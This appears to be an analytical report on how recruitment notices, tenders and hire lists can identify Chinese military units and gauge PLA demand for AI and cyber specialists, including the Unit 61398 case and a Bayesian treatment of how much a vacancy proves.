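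| Central | 32081 | Beijing | At least six units in Beijing | Tender, 2019 | Tender, 2017 |

Not every part of the map is based on recruitment notices. Costello took the Central base's designator and address from tenders, and used a recruitment page only for the base's other locations.

Costello also describes a sixth organization, the Cyberspace Operations Base, or Unit 32087, headquartered in Beijing. The base is responsible nationwide for offensive cyber operations, electronic warfare, psychological warfare and cybersecurity research. Its electronic warfare forces come under Unit 32090 in coastal Qinhuangdao. Its researchers, who look for software vulnerabilities and break encryption, come under Unit 32085 in Beijing. The base also oversees Unit 32070, part of a computing institute in Wuxi best known for the Sunway chips used in one of China's record-breaking supercomputers.

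The Cyberspace Operations Base has recruited on campus. In 2023, Beijing Normal University's career site hosted an officer-recruitment brochure with "32087" in the file name. Costello cites the brochure as one source for the base's several names, which include "Information Technology Force" and "Cybersecurity Base", and suggests that the unit's secrecy may explain why the names vary.

### Following the Southern base through its records

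*Volume 25 • Issue 8* (Hope, Costello and colleagues, 2025), the issue of the journal *China Brief* that contains the study, includes the web links behind the citations, so readers can separate recruitment pages from other records. The Southern base is a good test of whether a unit can be identified from its hiring, because most of the evidence for the base comes from hiring.

| Claim about the Southern base | Evidence cited |
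|---|---|
| Its designator is 32053 | A January 2018 page on the military's recruitment site; pages from two universities, March 2024 |
| Its headquarters is at a certain address in Guangzhou | A December 2017 page that appears to be a procurement record |
| It shares a site with Unit 75770, an older reconnaissance bureau | A Lanzhou University career page, February 2023 |
| It has at least ten offices, with sites in seven other cities | A Nanjing University recruitment page, 2019; a Peking University career page, March 2024 |
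| It is "likely" employer 242439 in the 2024 civilian plan | The plan itself |

The designator has the best support, from three pages spanning six years. The headquarters address depends on one page that was more than seven years old when Costello published. A satellite image of the site shows a compound there, but not who occupies it.

The link between the number and the base's name is harder to check. Costello gives the three citations for the number and none specifically for the name, so a reader has to open the cited pages to see whether any of them uses both.

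The latest dated record for this base is from 15 March 2024, five weeks before the PLA created the Cyberspace Force. Costello's conclusion that the base now belongs to the force is probably right, because the force inherited the Strategic Support Force's cyber units. But that is an inference from the reorganization, and the cited notices could not have shown it.

The civilian plan identifies employers by six-digit codes. Costello links five consecutive codes, 242438 to 242442, to reconnaissance bases, but the footnotes for all five name the Eastern base. This must be a mistake, since the second footnote, for example, belongs to the passage on the Southern base.

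Costello does not explain how the codes were matched to the bases, but the order of the codes may have helped. PLA announcements follow a fairly strict order of precedence, as the China Aerospace Studies Institute noted after the 2024 reorganization, and Costello lists the bases in such an order: east, south, west, north, center. Five consecutive codes could be matched to the bases in that order, although an unrelated employer in the sequence would make the later matches wrong. The codes begin with "24", the year of the intake, so they may have changed in the next round.

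### Where Costello is less certain

Costello states the five bases' existence, designators and locations as facts, but is more tentative about their rank, internal links and some of their sites. The bases "appear to be" at corps-leader grade, a high level in the PLA's system of ranking organizations. The study's summary omits "appear", so anyone who quotes only the summary will overstate the evidence for their grade.

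Other hedged conclusions include these:

- The Northern base "appears" to have a second site in Jinan.
- A former reconnaissance bureau in Kunming "likely" belongs to the Southern base.
- Unit 32085 "appears" to oversee Unit 32082, or at least to be affiliated with it.
- Unit 32070 "likely" refers only to the information security subsidiary of the Wuxi institute.
- The Cyberspace Operations Base is "likely" a critical factor in the growing skill and discipline of PLA hackers.

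The last of these has the least support from the hiring evidence. Notices can help show that the PLA brought its hackers under one organization, but not that the new organization made them better. Costello notes that the reforms roughly coincided with a 2015 US-China agreement to restrain cyber operations, which is another possible reason for the change in behavior.

### How identifications go wrong

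Renumbering can make one unit look like two. According to Costello, the Strategic Support Force had a block of only 100 designators, from 32001 to 32100. It let units keep their old designators where it could, and issued new ones mainly when it split, promoted or created a unit. A new designator on a recruitment notice may therefore belong to an older unit. For example, Unit 32082 is also known as 61770, and the Wuxi institute has two designators, 32070 and 32051.

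Splits cause the opposite problem, because parts of one old unit can belong to different bases. The headquarters of a former Navy reconnaissance bureau went to the Central base, while most of its subordinate units went to the Eastern base. The Kunming bureau may have been split too. Costello places it under the Southern base in the text, but lists its apparent successor, Unit 32066, under the Cyberspace Operations Base in a table. Both could be right, since some parts of the old bureaus seem to have moved to the operations base. An analyst who found a recruitment notice from Kunming would not know which base was hiring.

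Matching job notices to units by location is risky because units often share addresses. The Eastern, Southern and Central bases each share a site with an older reconnaissance bureau. The bureau may have become part of the base or may just share the site, and a notice that gives only the street address could come from either.

Copying errors also matter, because one wrong digit can point to a different unit. Costello gives a former Air Force bureau the number 95830 in one place and 95380 in another. The Navy facility in Beijing's Yanqing district is Unit 91709 in the text and Unit 91290 in a table. The text also implies that Unit 65016 was the old Shenyang bureau, while a table assigns the number to Jinan. These errors do not undermine the overall map of units, but anyone reusing a designator from it should check the original record.

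Readers cannot always check how a unit was identified. Two of the three citations for the operations base's alternative names link to files on an editor's computer, which readers cannot open. Job details on the Military Talent Network are also now behind an identity check. Without archived copies, later researchers will have to take some identifications on trust.

Telephone area codes can help locate an employer, but they can also mislead. In the 2023 officer plan, the Navy's "unit 3" listed several jobs in Qingdao with contact numbers in Huludao, across the Bohai Sea. The unit's headquarters could be in Huludao, or a personnel office there could be hiring for it. "Unit 3" also listed jobs in Beijing and Laiyang with local contact numbers.

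### Does Base 35 belong to the Information Support Force?

The Information Support Force's units are harder to identify than the Cyberspace Force's, because analysts disagree about which units it controls. Base 35 handles military mapping, surveying and weather data. Burke, a space researcher at CASI, writes in *PLA Reorganizes Space Information Support and Assurance Mission* that the prevailing Western understanding of the Information Support Force and of cover designators would place the base under that force.

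Burke is not convinced that Base 35's transfer to the Information Support Force is complete. The force's new designators start at 32001, but Base 35 is Unit 32020, close to the numbers that researchers associate with the Aerospace Force. Burke also found no clear evidence of new designators tying the base's units to the Information Support Force, although information about that force is generally available. The two forces may share the base for now.

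A weather vacancy can't show which force controls Base 35, because both forces recruit specialists in applied meteorology. Burke thinks the Aerospace Force probably needs them at its launch centers.

The 2023 officer plan contains another possible match, between the Strategic Support Force's "unit 06" and Base 35. Unit 06 wanted people for mapping in Nanjing, space weather forecasting in Beijing, and gravity and magnetic surveys in Guangzhou, a combination that resembles Base 35's work. However, "unit 08" in Xi'an was also hiring space weather forecasters, so the resemblance justifies looking for more records but isn't enough to identify unit 06.

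### What the map says about AI

Costello's study does not mention AI. The Cyberspace Force may well use it, since AI can find software flaws and sort intercepted messages. Jamestown's *Cyberspace Force Equipment at the 2025 Military Parade* (2025) calls the force a key unit in the PLA's pursuit of intelligentized warfare, but that is a judgment about its role. Neither publication links any of the force's units to an AI vacancy.

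Most of what Costello reports about the units' activities comes from sources other than hiring. Satellite images of Unit 32090's sites show large antennas, which Costello interprets as equipment for tracking and jamming satellites. Costello connects Unit 32082 to a research institute whose members the United States charged in 2020 with hacking Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Without such records, a unit's work can remain obscure even when its number, city and parent organization are known.

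The evidence for the Information Support Force is similar. Burke writes that the CMC expects the force to lead the merging of mapping, weather and satellite data for commanders. AI would be useful for this work, but Burke cites no AI vacancies in the force. The closest link to data skills is Base 35's contact with Aerospace Information University, a new civilian institution in Jinan, about training people to work with geographic data. As of February 2026, the university had not properly begun operating.

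The officer plan often describes relevant jobs without naming the employer. In 2023, it listed openings for three platoon leaders and an assistant engineer for "drone application" under the Army's "unit 1". This is good evidence that some Army units needed officers to work with drones, but it does not identify the units or show that the drones use AI.

The Strategic Support Force's "unit 49" in Luoyang sought two assistant engineers to research uses of high-power microwaves and lasers. It listed AI first among the eight disciplines it would accept. AI could help a microwave or laser weapon track its target, but the unit also accepted mechanical engineers and physicists, so the recruits may have done no AI work.

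An analyst might connect a job like this to a known unit through the contact details in the notice. If the same office telephone number appeared on a campus notice with a cover designator, the two notices would very likely come from the same employer or from a personnel office shared by two employers. The analyst could then look for research papers and tenders under that designator to find out whether the unit works on AI.

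## Are advertised posts filled, and by whom?

The PLA does not publish the share of advertised posts it fills. The closest available figure is for 2018, when Mei and Blasko's estimate of actual hiring was about 61% of the number of civilian posts advertised. That was the first round after the military reforms, and few of the posts involved AI, so the figure is a poor guide to AI hiring today. But it suggests that counting vacancies can overstate the number of recruits.

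### From application to appointment

The CMC's Political Work Department (中央军委政治工作部) described the whole selection process in its announcement for the 2026 intake, but outsiders can see the results of only two steps.

| Step | Timing | Who decides | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and first review | 3–15 November 2025, including changes of post | Political staff of the service, theater command or other parent body | Nothing |
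| Written test | 14 December 2025 | Political Work Department | A shortlist for each post |
| Interview | After scores came out in late January 2026 | The employer or its parent body | Nothing |
| Medical examination | After the interview | A designated hospital | Nothing |
| Selection for vetting | After the medical | The employer | Nothing, except for arts, sports and broadcasting posts |
| Political vetting | After selection | Local conscription offices and police | Nothing |
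| Proposed hires | Five working days of public notice | The employer, with a check by its parent body | Name, sex, exam number, post and cutoff score |
| Final approval | From May 2026 | The parent body | Nothing |

Each applicant could choose only one post. The written test had a common paper and a specialist paper, and the department set each pass mark so that 90% of candidates would pass. At least 80% of candidates across the whole round should therefore have passed both papers. Because the test mainly ranks people, a shortage of good computing candidates would seldom lead to a high failure rate.

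Employers have more influence over the interview, which counts for 40% of the final score, compared with 30% for each paper. They can ask candidates to answer technical questions, give a trial lecture or operate equipment. Anyone who scores below 60 out of 100 is rejected, even if there are no other candidates.

The employer then sends the highest scorers for political vetting, and normally picks 20% more people than it needs as a reserve in case some fail or withdraw. For a single opening, the reserve is presumably one person. If the reserve runs out, the employer may go back to lower-ranked candidates who passed the interview and the medical. A post that is still empty after that probably had very few acceptable candidates, although the employer doesn't have to try every remaining candidate.

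Some candidates get bonus marks unrelated to technical skill. Spouses and children of serving personnel, for example, get five extra marks on the common paper, and the largest bonus is 15. These bonuses add between 1.5 and 4.5 points to the final score, which could decide a close contest but would not make up for a bad interview. The PLA also reserves some posts for military spouses and the families of personnel who died in service. Analysts should exclude those posts from a fill rate because they offer little evidence about the wider market for a specialty.

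### Who can skip the exam

Candidates can skip the exam and go straight to the interview for posts that require a doctorate, or a master's degree in science, engineering or medicine from a "Double First-Class" university and discipline. The Political Work Department explained in its applicants' guide that, for the master's waiver, the discipline itself has to be on the state's list for that university. A computing graduate from a famous university would therefore have to sit the exam if computing there is not on the list.

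A master's degree in intelligence science, the discipline closest to AI, may also be less useful for skipping the exam than one in computer science. The guide uses the 2022 postgraduate catalog to define science, engineering and medicine, and that catalog puts intelligence science in a separate interdisciplinary group.

The exam waiver suggests that the PLA expects highly educated people to be harder to recruit, since someone with several job offers has little reason to spend weeks preparing for a general exam. The department also charges these applicants no fee and gives them until 31 December to finish their degrees, five months later than everyone else. But the PLA may waive the exam simply because an employer can learn more about a researcher from a doctorate than from two short exam papers.

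The waiver is weak evidence of a shortage in AI. It covers people with doctorates in Marxist theory as well as roboticists, and it excludes AI engineers with only a bachelor's degree, however skilled. The 2026 rules did make one allowance for scarce skills, by letting parent bodies further relax the minimum height for specialists they urgently needed. The 2027 announcement no longer includes that exception, though it may have moved to the applicants' guide.

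### Estimating a fill rate from the lists

The lists of proposed hires include the post each person would take, so an analyst can match them to the original plan:

fill rate ≈ posts with a proposed hire ÷ posts advertised

This works for posts with one opening. For posts with several openings, the analyst would instead count people, up to the number of openings.

Estimates of how many posts were filled are likely to be too high if they rely on lists of recruits, because the lists do not mark withdrawals. Suppose the PLA advertises 50 computing posts, each for one person, and the first lists name 44 people. Six of them drop out, and later lists name replacements for four. Counting every name gives 48 recruits, or 96%. Counting each post once gives 44, or 88%. The true figure is 42, or 84%, because two of the posts are empty again.

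The shortlists can show roughly where recruitment failed. If nobody was shortlisted for a post, it had no applicants, or none who passed the review and the exam. If a post had a shortlist but no proposed hire, the candidates were rejected or dropped out at the interview, medical or vetting stage, or they took other jobs.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate like this for the PLA's technical posts, so the fill rate for its AI jobs is unknown. The 2026 intake is the best place to start because parent bodies had to publish that year's proposed hires on their own websites as well as on the Military Talent Network. The 2027 announcement mentions only the network, and the identity check may leave outsiders with no 2027 post plan to match the names against. The notice period is only five working days, so anyone collecting the lists has to save them quickly. Calculating a fill rate requires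 only totals, so the analyst can discard the names after removing duplicates.

Even a complete set of lists would show little about who took the jobs. The lists omit recruits' degrees, disciplines, universities and previous employers, so they can't show whether an AI post went to someone trained in AI. They also come before final approval and the six-month probation period, and they cover only the open civilian round, which leaves out officers, postdoctoral researchers and contract staff.

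That gap matters for NUDT (国防科技大学), whose strict degree requirements may leave very few eligible candidates for each of its 11 officer posts. One withdrawal would lower the plan's fill rate by nine percentage points.

### Why the same job comes back

A vacancy may reappear the following year because nobody suitable applied, the first recruit left, the unit wants a second person for the same work, or someone copied last year's text. Posts exempt from the exam can also reappear within a single round, since the PLA releases them in batches.

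Some posts also reappear in later notices because of the recruitment calendar. Under the 2027 rules, employers must name any replacements before approvals end. If a recruit withdraws after that, the post will probably stay empty until the next round. Recruits also lose their places if they don't get their degrees in time.

The CMC Audit Office (中央军委审计署) planned to recruit about 130 civilian personnel in each of two successive years, all for vacant posts. Its two brochures don't show how many of the second year's vacancies were left unfilled from the first, so the hire lists are needed to estimate this. If the first year's lists named only 60 people, about 70 vacancies could have carried over, whereas if they named 120, most of the second year's vacancies would be ones that had opened since or that the office had not yet tried to fill.

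Employers can also try to recruit through another channel. For the 2025 intake, the Audit Office sought computing graduates as officers as well as civilians. If a civilian computing post was no longer advertised the next year, the office might have given the work to an officer.

A post that disappears may also have gone unfilled. For arts, sports and broadcasting jobs, the PLA generally reduces the number of openings or cancels the post when there are fewer than three applicants per opening. The 2026 guide has no such rule for technical posts, but an employer could still give up on filling one.

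### Pay and competition from AI companies

The Audit Office's brochure for the 2026 intake gives the clearest recent figures for standard civilian pay. They are for new graduates in technical posts in Beijing, in yuan a month:

| Degree | During probation | After probation | Approximate take-home pay with housing subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 7,700 | 8,200 | 11,000 |
| Master's | 8,100 | 9,000 | 12,000 |
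| Doctorate | 9,200 | 11,000 | 15,000 |

The PLA pays recruits with a doctorate only about 4,000 yuan a month more than those with a bachelor's degree. It pays an additional housing subsidy in just nine expensive cities, so recruits elsewhere usually take home less.

AI companies can pay much more than the PLA. In a chapter of Frohman and Rausch's *The PLA's Long March toward a World-Class Military* (2025), Hundman estimates that a new PLA cyber expert might have earned 84,000 yuan a year in 2018, while one at Alibaba could start at more than 50,000 a month. The Alibaba salary is about seven times as high. By 2023, the PLA Air Force was reportedly offering about 144,000 yuan a year to people with graduate degrees in technical roles. This equals the 12,000 a month that the Audit Office offers a master's graduate, which suggests that standard pay has changed little since. Some highly educated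 PLA personnel now earn close to the average for China's biggest cities, but AI specialists can get jobs that pay more than that average.

The PLA can offer more when it wants to, as the AMS software-testing team and NUDT's call to researchers overseas show. It is therefore most likely to lose people who are good enough for an AI company but not senior enough for special terms.

Military jobs can offer attractions besides pay. The Audit Office promotes its city-center offices, family healthcare and schooling, and the chance of a Beijing residence permit, which is allocated through a quota and points system that favors the highly educated. These benefits could matter a lot to someone starting a family. A unit at a remote test range would struggle to match them, so AI posts there may be harder to fill than identical posts in Beijing.

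### Delays, vetting and careers

Applicants for the 2027 intake wait about six months between registration and the first approvals, and a company can make them an offer at any time in that period. Applicants who already have jobs also need written consent from their employer by the interview, so an engineer at an AI company would have to reveal a plan to leave months before knowing whether the PLA would hire them.

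Candidates can fail vetting for police detention, politically sensitive statements, or recorded links with certain foreign organizations, among other reasons. Investigators also check travel abroad and relatives' records. AI researchers often study or collaborate overseas, so these checks may discourage some of them from applying. Graduates returning from foreign universities can still apply if the Ministry of Education certifies their qualifications. The PLA does not report how many candidates fail vetting, so there is no way to know whether AI specialists fail more often than others.

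People who withdraw after being named as proposed hires cannot apply again for three years. Withdrawals have probably caused the PLA some trouble, or it would not need this rule, but the rule is not evidence that they are common or that AI specialists are the ones withdrawing. It also gives candidates with doubts a reason to withdraw before their names are published, and those withdrawals would not appear in the lists of proposed hires.

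Career limits may discourage more experienced people. The 2026 round covered technical posts only up to the middle level, so a senior AI researcher would need a direct appointment or another route. Among officers, graduates recruited directly from civilian universities seem to fill technical gaps rather than rise into military leadership, according to an analysis of promotions cited by Hundman.

Evidence on retention is mostly indirect, because the PLA does not publish resignation rates. By January 2024, it was offering science and engineering graduates at least 56 benefits for enlisting, from help with moving to a major city to priority rail tickets. Hundman interprets the growing list of incentives as a sign that leaders are worried about morale and retention. Repeated reorganizations have also disrupted careers by changing jobs and promotion requirements. In 2022, the CMC introduced measures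 to help its scientists innovate, and one naval research institute responded by trying to cut the administrative work that kept its staff from research.

### Many applicants, but perhaps not the right ones

Chinese military writers say that the PLA lacks some of the people it needs for AI. In *PLA Watch #2*, Morris and Gao (2025) describe three opinion pieces that the PLA's official newspaper ran in February 2025. One called for incentives to attract and keep top talent, and another, by an AMS author, called for investment in people who do basic research. In Frohman and Rausch's volume, Nouwens finds that PLA researchers see a lack of talent, unreliable systems and poor data as significant obstacles to using AI in command.

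Recruitment cannot fix every gap in AI knowledge. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 articles from PLA-affiliated publications and found concern about weak AI literacy among military decision-makers. Hiring more engineers would not teach a commander when to trust an AI system. Contributors to these publications who want better training or higher pay also have a reason to emphasize shortages, so the articles are better evidence of what worries the PLA than of how many posts are empty.

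The PLA is not short of educated people in general. Morris and Gao report that 29.9% of its active-duty personnel had at least a bachelor's degree in 2020, compared with 22.5% in the US military. Hundman's figure for "college-educated" personnel that year is much higher, at about 57%, probably because it includes people with three-year diplomas.

Demand for secure state jobs is also very strong. Zou (2025), in *Millions vie for civil service jobs*, reports that 2.83 million people sat the national civil service exam for 38,100 positions, or about 74 for each. Another 890,000 qualified but did not take it. These figures are only a proxy for demand for PLA posts, because the PLA's announcements give no applicant total. The civil service exam took place two weeks before the PLA's written test, so many people could have sat both. Some of the PLA's applicants will therefore drop out if the civil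 service accepts them.

Recruitment can attract many applicants overall and still fall short of specialists. If nine office jobs each draw 100 applicants and one AI post requiring a doctorate draws none, the AI post stays empty even though the average is 90 applicants per post.

The growing supply of AI graduates should help the PLA fill posts, but it will help with junior posts first. Students from the first large cohorts of China's undergraduate AI major could have a master's degree by about 2026, but few are likely to have a doctorate before the end of the decade. The PLA can probably fill most ordinary computing posts in large cities, but it probably has more trouble recruiting experienced AI engineers and people with new doctorates. Fill rates by degree level would be the best test of this.

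### Does repeated advertising mean priority or shortage?

An employer that advertises the same AI job every year clearly has a continuing use for it, but the job may not be a high priority. The employer's actions after each recruitment round are better evidence of how much it prioritizes the job.

| Result of the first round | What the employer does next | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Filled | Advertises more openings for the same work | Growing priority |
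| Filled | Advertises one opening again | Staff turnover, or modest growth |
| Empty | Repeats the notice unchanged | Shortage, with priority unclear |
| Empty | Raises pay, accepts more disciplines or adds a hiring route | Priority and shortage |
| Empty | Stops advertising | Low priority, or a transfer from inside the PLA |

The AMS team's 2024 file advertises through four routes at once and offers some recruits high pay. This seems most consistent with a team that both badly needed people and doubted that the normal route would supply them. Without an earlier notice from the team, though, there is no way to tell whether it had already tried that route and failed.

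## How reliably does hiring point to a real program?

A vacancy is reliable evidence that an employer wants a skill, but much weaker evidence that the employer is running a program, meaning a funded, organized effort to develop or field a capability. In the best-documented case, an old recruitment notice for a PLA hacking unit in Shanghai fit what US prosecutors later alleged, but the notice alone was not enough to show that the unit was breaking into foreign companies.

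### From a vacancy to a working capability

An analyst might cite a recruitment notice to claim that a unit wants a skill, has hired someone with it, is running a program, or has fielded a capability, but each of these claims needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Further evidence needed | How the claim can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The unit wants a skill | An official, dated notice that describes the work | The text is old, or the listed discipline is only a broad filter |
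| The unit has hired someone with the skill | A list of proposed hires, then papers or patents from the unit in that field | The recruit withdrew or came from another field |
| The unit is running a program | A budget, a contract, a named project or several staff publishing on one task | The recruit teaches, maintains systems or does general research |
| The unit has fielded a capability | Delivery records, operator training, or signs of use in exercises or operations | The prototype failed or never left the laboratory |

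Units don't have to follow these steps in order. A unit can start a program with academy graduates or a contractor's engineers and advertise later, so a program may exist even if a post is unfilled. It can also hire late in a program, for example to maintain a system that troops already use.

Inferring a program from a hire is especially risky because skilled people can do many kinds of work. If a unit hires two people with doctorates in computer vision, they could be building software to recognize ships, teaching cadets or digitizing an archive. A contract for thousands of labeled ship images would favor the first explanation, but it wouldn't show that the software worked or that any aircraft carried it.

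### Other reasons to advertise

Other than a new program, the simplest explanation for a hiring notice is that someone left. A unit that loses its only machine-learning specialist will want another, and its notice may look exactly like one for a new post. A university may also need someone to teach an existing course.

Routine computing is another common explanation. In July 2025, NUDT sought a contractor to upgrade its graduate admissions and training software, including its course selection and timetabling tools. A job maintaining that software would require computing skills but have nothing to do with weapons.

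Labels like "smart" and "intelligent" can make such work look like AI. In another request that month, NUDT wanted a "smart teaching platform" and an "intelligent" system for collecting and analyzing data. Its requirements for the teaching resources included uploading documents and videos and connecting to existing systems. A job notice for the same work could accurately use the word "intelligent" even if the job involved no machine learning.

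The PLA could also publish a notice to impress or mislead foreign readers. This is hard to rule out in any single case, but real graduates would apply to a false notice, which is a reason not to publish one. Employers also have a more ordinary reason to exaggerate, because they want to attract those graduates, so boasts about prestige deserve little weight. The software-testing team at AMS (军事科学院) told applicants that people regard the academy as the "aircraft carrier" of military research. The AMS Institute of Systems Engineering (军事科学院系统工程研究院) advertised its three academicians and 14 first-class military science prizes.

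### Unit 61398: a notice and a later indictment

On 13 May 2004, Zhejiang University's computer science college announced that Unit 61398, in Shanghai's Pudong district, was recruiting master's students. Students from the 2003 class who signed up would receive 5,000 yuan a year and work for the PLA after graduation. The translation of the announcement in Chinascope's *Chinese Military Cyber Attack Unit Recruits Computer Science Students* does not describe the unit's mission.

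Almost nine years later, the US security company Mandiant concluded that Unit 61398 was very probably behind a hacking group that had stolen data from at least 141 organizations since 2006. Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) cites recruitment at Zhejiang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology as evidence that the unit wanted people with advanced computing skills and good English.

Recruitment was a small part of the case. Mandiant also used:

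- Network records, which led to four large networks in Shanghai, two of them serving Pudong. In 97% of the 1,905 remote logins that Mandiant observed, the intruders used a simplified Chinese keyboard setting.
- Research papers on subjects such as network security, whose authors gave Unit 61398 as their affiliation.
- Public records of a 12-story building that a contractor finished for the unit in early 2007. Mandiant estimated that it could hold about 2,000 people.
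- An internal China Telecom memo about fiber-optic lines for the unit. The memo equated Unit 61398 with the Second Bureau of the General Staff's Third Department, which was then the PLA's signals intelligence organization.

Mandiant started with the hackers, looked for an organization that fit them, and used hiring to check the fit. Costello instead used notices to help locate units. The only other explanation Mandiant allowed, which it considered unlikely, was that a second secret organization of Chinese speakers was running a similar campaign just outside the unit's gates.

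The hiring evidence was weaker than Mandiant's present-tense wording suggests. Mandiant wrote that the unit "aggressively recruits" students, but the web address of the Harbin page contains a date in February 2004, and the Zhejiang page is probably the notice from May 2004.

Mandiant also listed "profession codes" for the unit's positions and the proficiencies each required. The list looks like an extract from a postgraduate admissions catalog. Codes 101, 201 and 301 refer to national exam papers in politics, English and mathematics that applicants for engineering master's degrees in China commonly take. The English paper is therefore poor evidence that the unit had a special need for English. Mandiant had better evidence in the biography of a former member who trained there as an English linguist, and in the fact that 87% of the victims were headquartered in English-speaking countries.

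The main later check is the 2014 indictment *United States of America v. Wang Dong*, from a US federal court in Pennsylvania. It charges five men whom the US Department of Justice described as officers of Unit 61398.

| | Notice, 2004 | Mandiant, 2013 | Indictment, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Pudong, Shanghai | Datong Road, Pudong | Near 208 Datong Road, Pudong |
| People | Master's students in computer science | Hundreds or thousands of staff, many with computing skills | Three alleged hackers and two people who managed internet domains for them |
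| Work | Not described | Theft from at least 141 organizations | Hacking of five companies and a labor union |
| Period | Recruiting in May 2004 | From 2006 or earlier | About 2006 to April 2014 |

The indictment supports Mandiant's identification in detail. One defendant's alleged alias matches an online persona that Mandiant had linked to the group. These are allegations, and US investigators may have used some of the same intrusion data as Mandiant, so the two accounts may not be fully independent. But prosecutors also described working hours that no job notice could have revealed. At one internet provider, the group typically switched its malicious domains on when the Shanghai working day began, and off at lunchtime, in the evening and at weekends.

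The notice gave the right place and skill. Students from the 2003 class probably graduated in about 2006, when the alleged hacking began, though there is no public evidence that any of them took part. A computing recruit at a hacking unit could also spend time on other work. According to the indictment, the unit assigned one defendant to do programming for a state-owned company from about 2006 to 2009, including work on a secret database on the iron and steel industries. He also allegedly managed domains for the hackers, so an analyst who guessed either database work or hacking would have been partly right.

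### Military recruits who were cooks and mechanics

A 2010 case shows how recruitment can mislead. Reuters' *Probe Traces Google Hack to Chinese Schools* (2010) repeated a New York Times report that investigators had traced attacks on Google and other companies to Shanghai Jiaotong University and Lanxiang Vocational School. Lanxiang reportedly had ties to the military. According to InformationWeek's *Chinese students are involved in Google Cyberattack* (2010), the newspaper also reported that Lanxiang trained computer scientists for the armed forces.

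The school gave a very different account. In SHINE's *School refutes claim linking it to alleged Google cyber attacks*, an official said the military had recruited 38 of the school's students since 2006, for their skills in car repair, cooking and welding. The school had about 20,000 students, and its computer course covered Photoshop, 3D drawing and Microsoft Word.

A reader's comment on Global Voices' *Chinese netizens make fun of charges for hacking Google* (2010) suggests how the misunderstanding may have spread. According to the comment, one website had linked Lanxiang to the military because of a report about 17 graduates who enlisted. The graduates were cooks and mechanics, but the website had translated *jishu*, which can mean "technical" or "technology", as "technology".

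Neither rebuttal is strong evidence, since one comes from the school defending itself and the other from a reader's comment. eCampus News' *Schools in China say they weren't behind hacking* (2010) reported that both schools denied involvement. The attacks could still have passed through their networks, because hackers often route traffic through computers they have taken over. But if the school's figures are right, the enlistments were not evidence of a cyber program. Analysts could misread the recruitment of targeted-training NCOs in the same way, because their "technical" posts are often equipment repair jobs.

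Clear counterexamples, in which a unit advertised for AI specialists but later records showed that it had no program, are harder to find. Companies and prosecutors publish when they discover something, and they have no reason to announce that a vacancy did not lead to a program.

### Why success in cyber cases may not carry over to AI

People tend to remember the confirmed cases, which makes recruitment notices seem a more reliable sign of a real program than they are. Suppose 50 PLA units posted notices for computer science graduates in 2004, and investigators later exposed hacking by five of them. A notice would have preceded every exposure, but an analyst who predicted hacking from all 50 notices would have been proved right only 10% of the time. The true success rate would be unknown, because some of the other 45 units may have had programs that nobody discovered.

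A fair test would start with every notice from a chosen year. The analyst would write down a prediction for each one before looking for further evidence, then report the failures and unresolved cases along with the successes.

AI programs are also harder to confirm than hacking. Hackers leave traces on their victims' computers, and Mandiant could study those traces because victims hired it to investigate. If the PLA uses a closed network to train a model that plans supply routes, no foreign company will find traces of the model on its own servers. Outsiders may see an AI-equipped drone at a parade, but they can't easily tell how much of the flying its software does.

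Hiring is also less closely tied to results in AI than in hacking. A few skilled people with ordinary computers can break into a poorly defended company, but an AI system for finding submarines also needs sonar recordings, computing power and a ship to carry it. The PLA could hire the right engineers and still lack the recordings. Finally, AI skills now appear in job advertisements across the Chinese economy, so a unit's request for them is weaker evidence of a special program, since the unit may only be keeping up with the market.

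### How much should a notice change an analyst's mind?

Bayes' rule gives a way to answer this. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the program exists, divided by the probability of seeing it if the program doesn't exist.

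Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a unit has an AI program, which gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The analyst estimates that 60% of units with such a program would publish a certain kind of notice, as would 30% of units without one. Because the notice is twice as likely if the program exists, finding one doubles the odds to 0.5, a probability of about 33%. If the analyst then finds independent evidence that is five times as likely with a program as without one, such as a contract, the odds rise to 2.5, a probability of about 71%.

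| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability of a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.25 | 20% |
| Notice | 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Notice and independent evidence | 5 | 2.5 | 71% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ratios for PLA notices. But the example shows why an analyst who has only the notice should think that a program probably doesn't exist.

The other reasons to advertise matter because they raise the share of units without a program that would publish the same notice. If that share were 50%, the ratio would fall to 1.2 and the probability would reach only 23%. The starting estimate also matters, since an analyst who began at 5% would end at about 34% after seeing both pieces of evidence.

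The absence of a recruitment notice is only weak evidence that a unit has no program. In the original example, 40% of units with a program and 70% of units without one would publish no such notice. By the same method, finding none would lower the probability of a program from 20% to 12.5%.

### Four copies of one description

Multiplying the ratios like this works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. The AMS team described its work in the same words in all four parts of its 2024 file. If an analyst treated these as four separate signals, each with a ratio of two, the odds would rise from 0.25 to 4 and the probability to 80%. But once the team had written the description, it was likely to paste it into the other parts whether or not the claims were true. The three copies add almost no evidence, so the probability should stay at about 33%.

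Ten university pages that repost the same vacancy count as one piece of evidence. The Lanxiang coverage had the same weakness, because Reuters and InformationWeek were both relaying a New York Times report, which relied on unnamed people.

Sources can also overlap in part. A unit's staff might use one planning document to write both a job notice and a contract request. The request would still add some evidence, because the unit has moved closer to spending money, but any exaggeration in the plan would appear in both texts. The analyst might therefore reduce the second ratio from 5 to 1.5, which would give a probability of 43% instead of 71%.

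To judge the overlap between two documents, an analyst should estimate how likely the second would be if the first existed but there were no program. An exact copy would be very likely even then, so the likelihood ratio is close to one.

### Trying to match a notice to a contract

Procurement records are the obvious source of independent evidence, and Georgetown's CSET has published two large studies of them. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices that included a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years.

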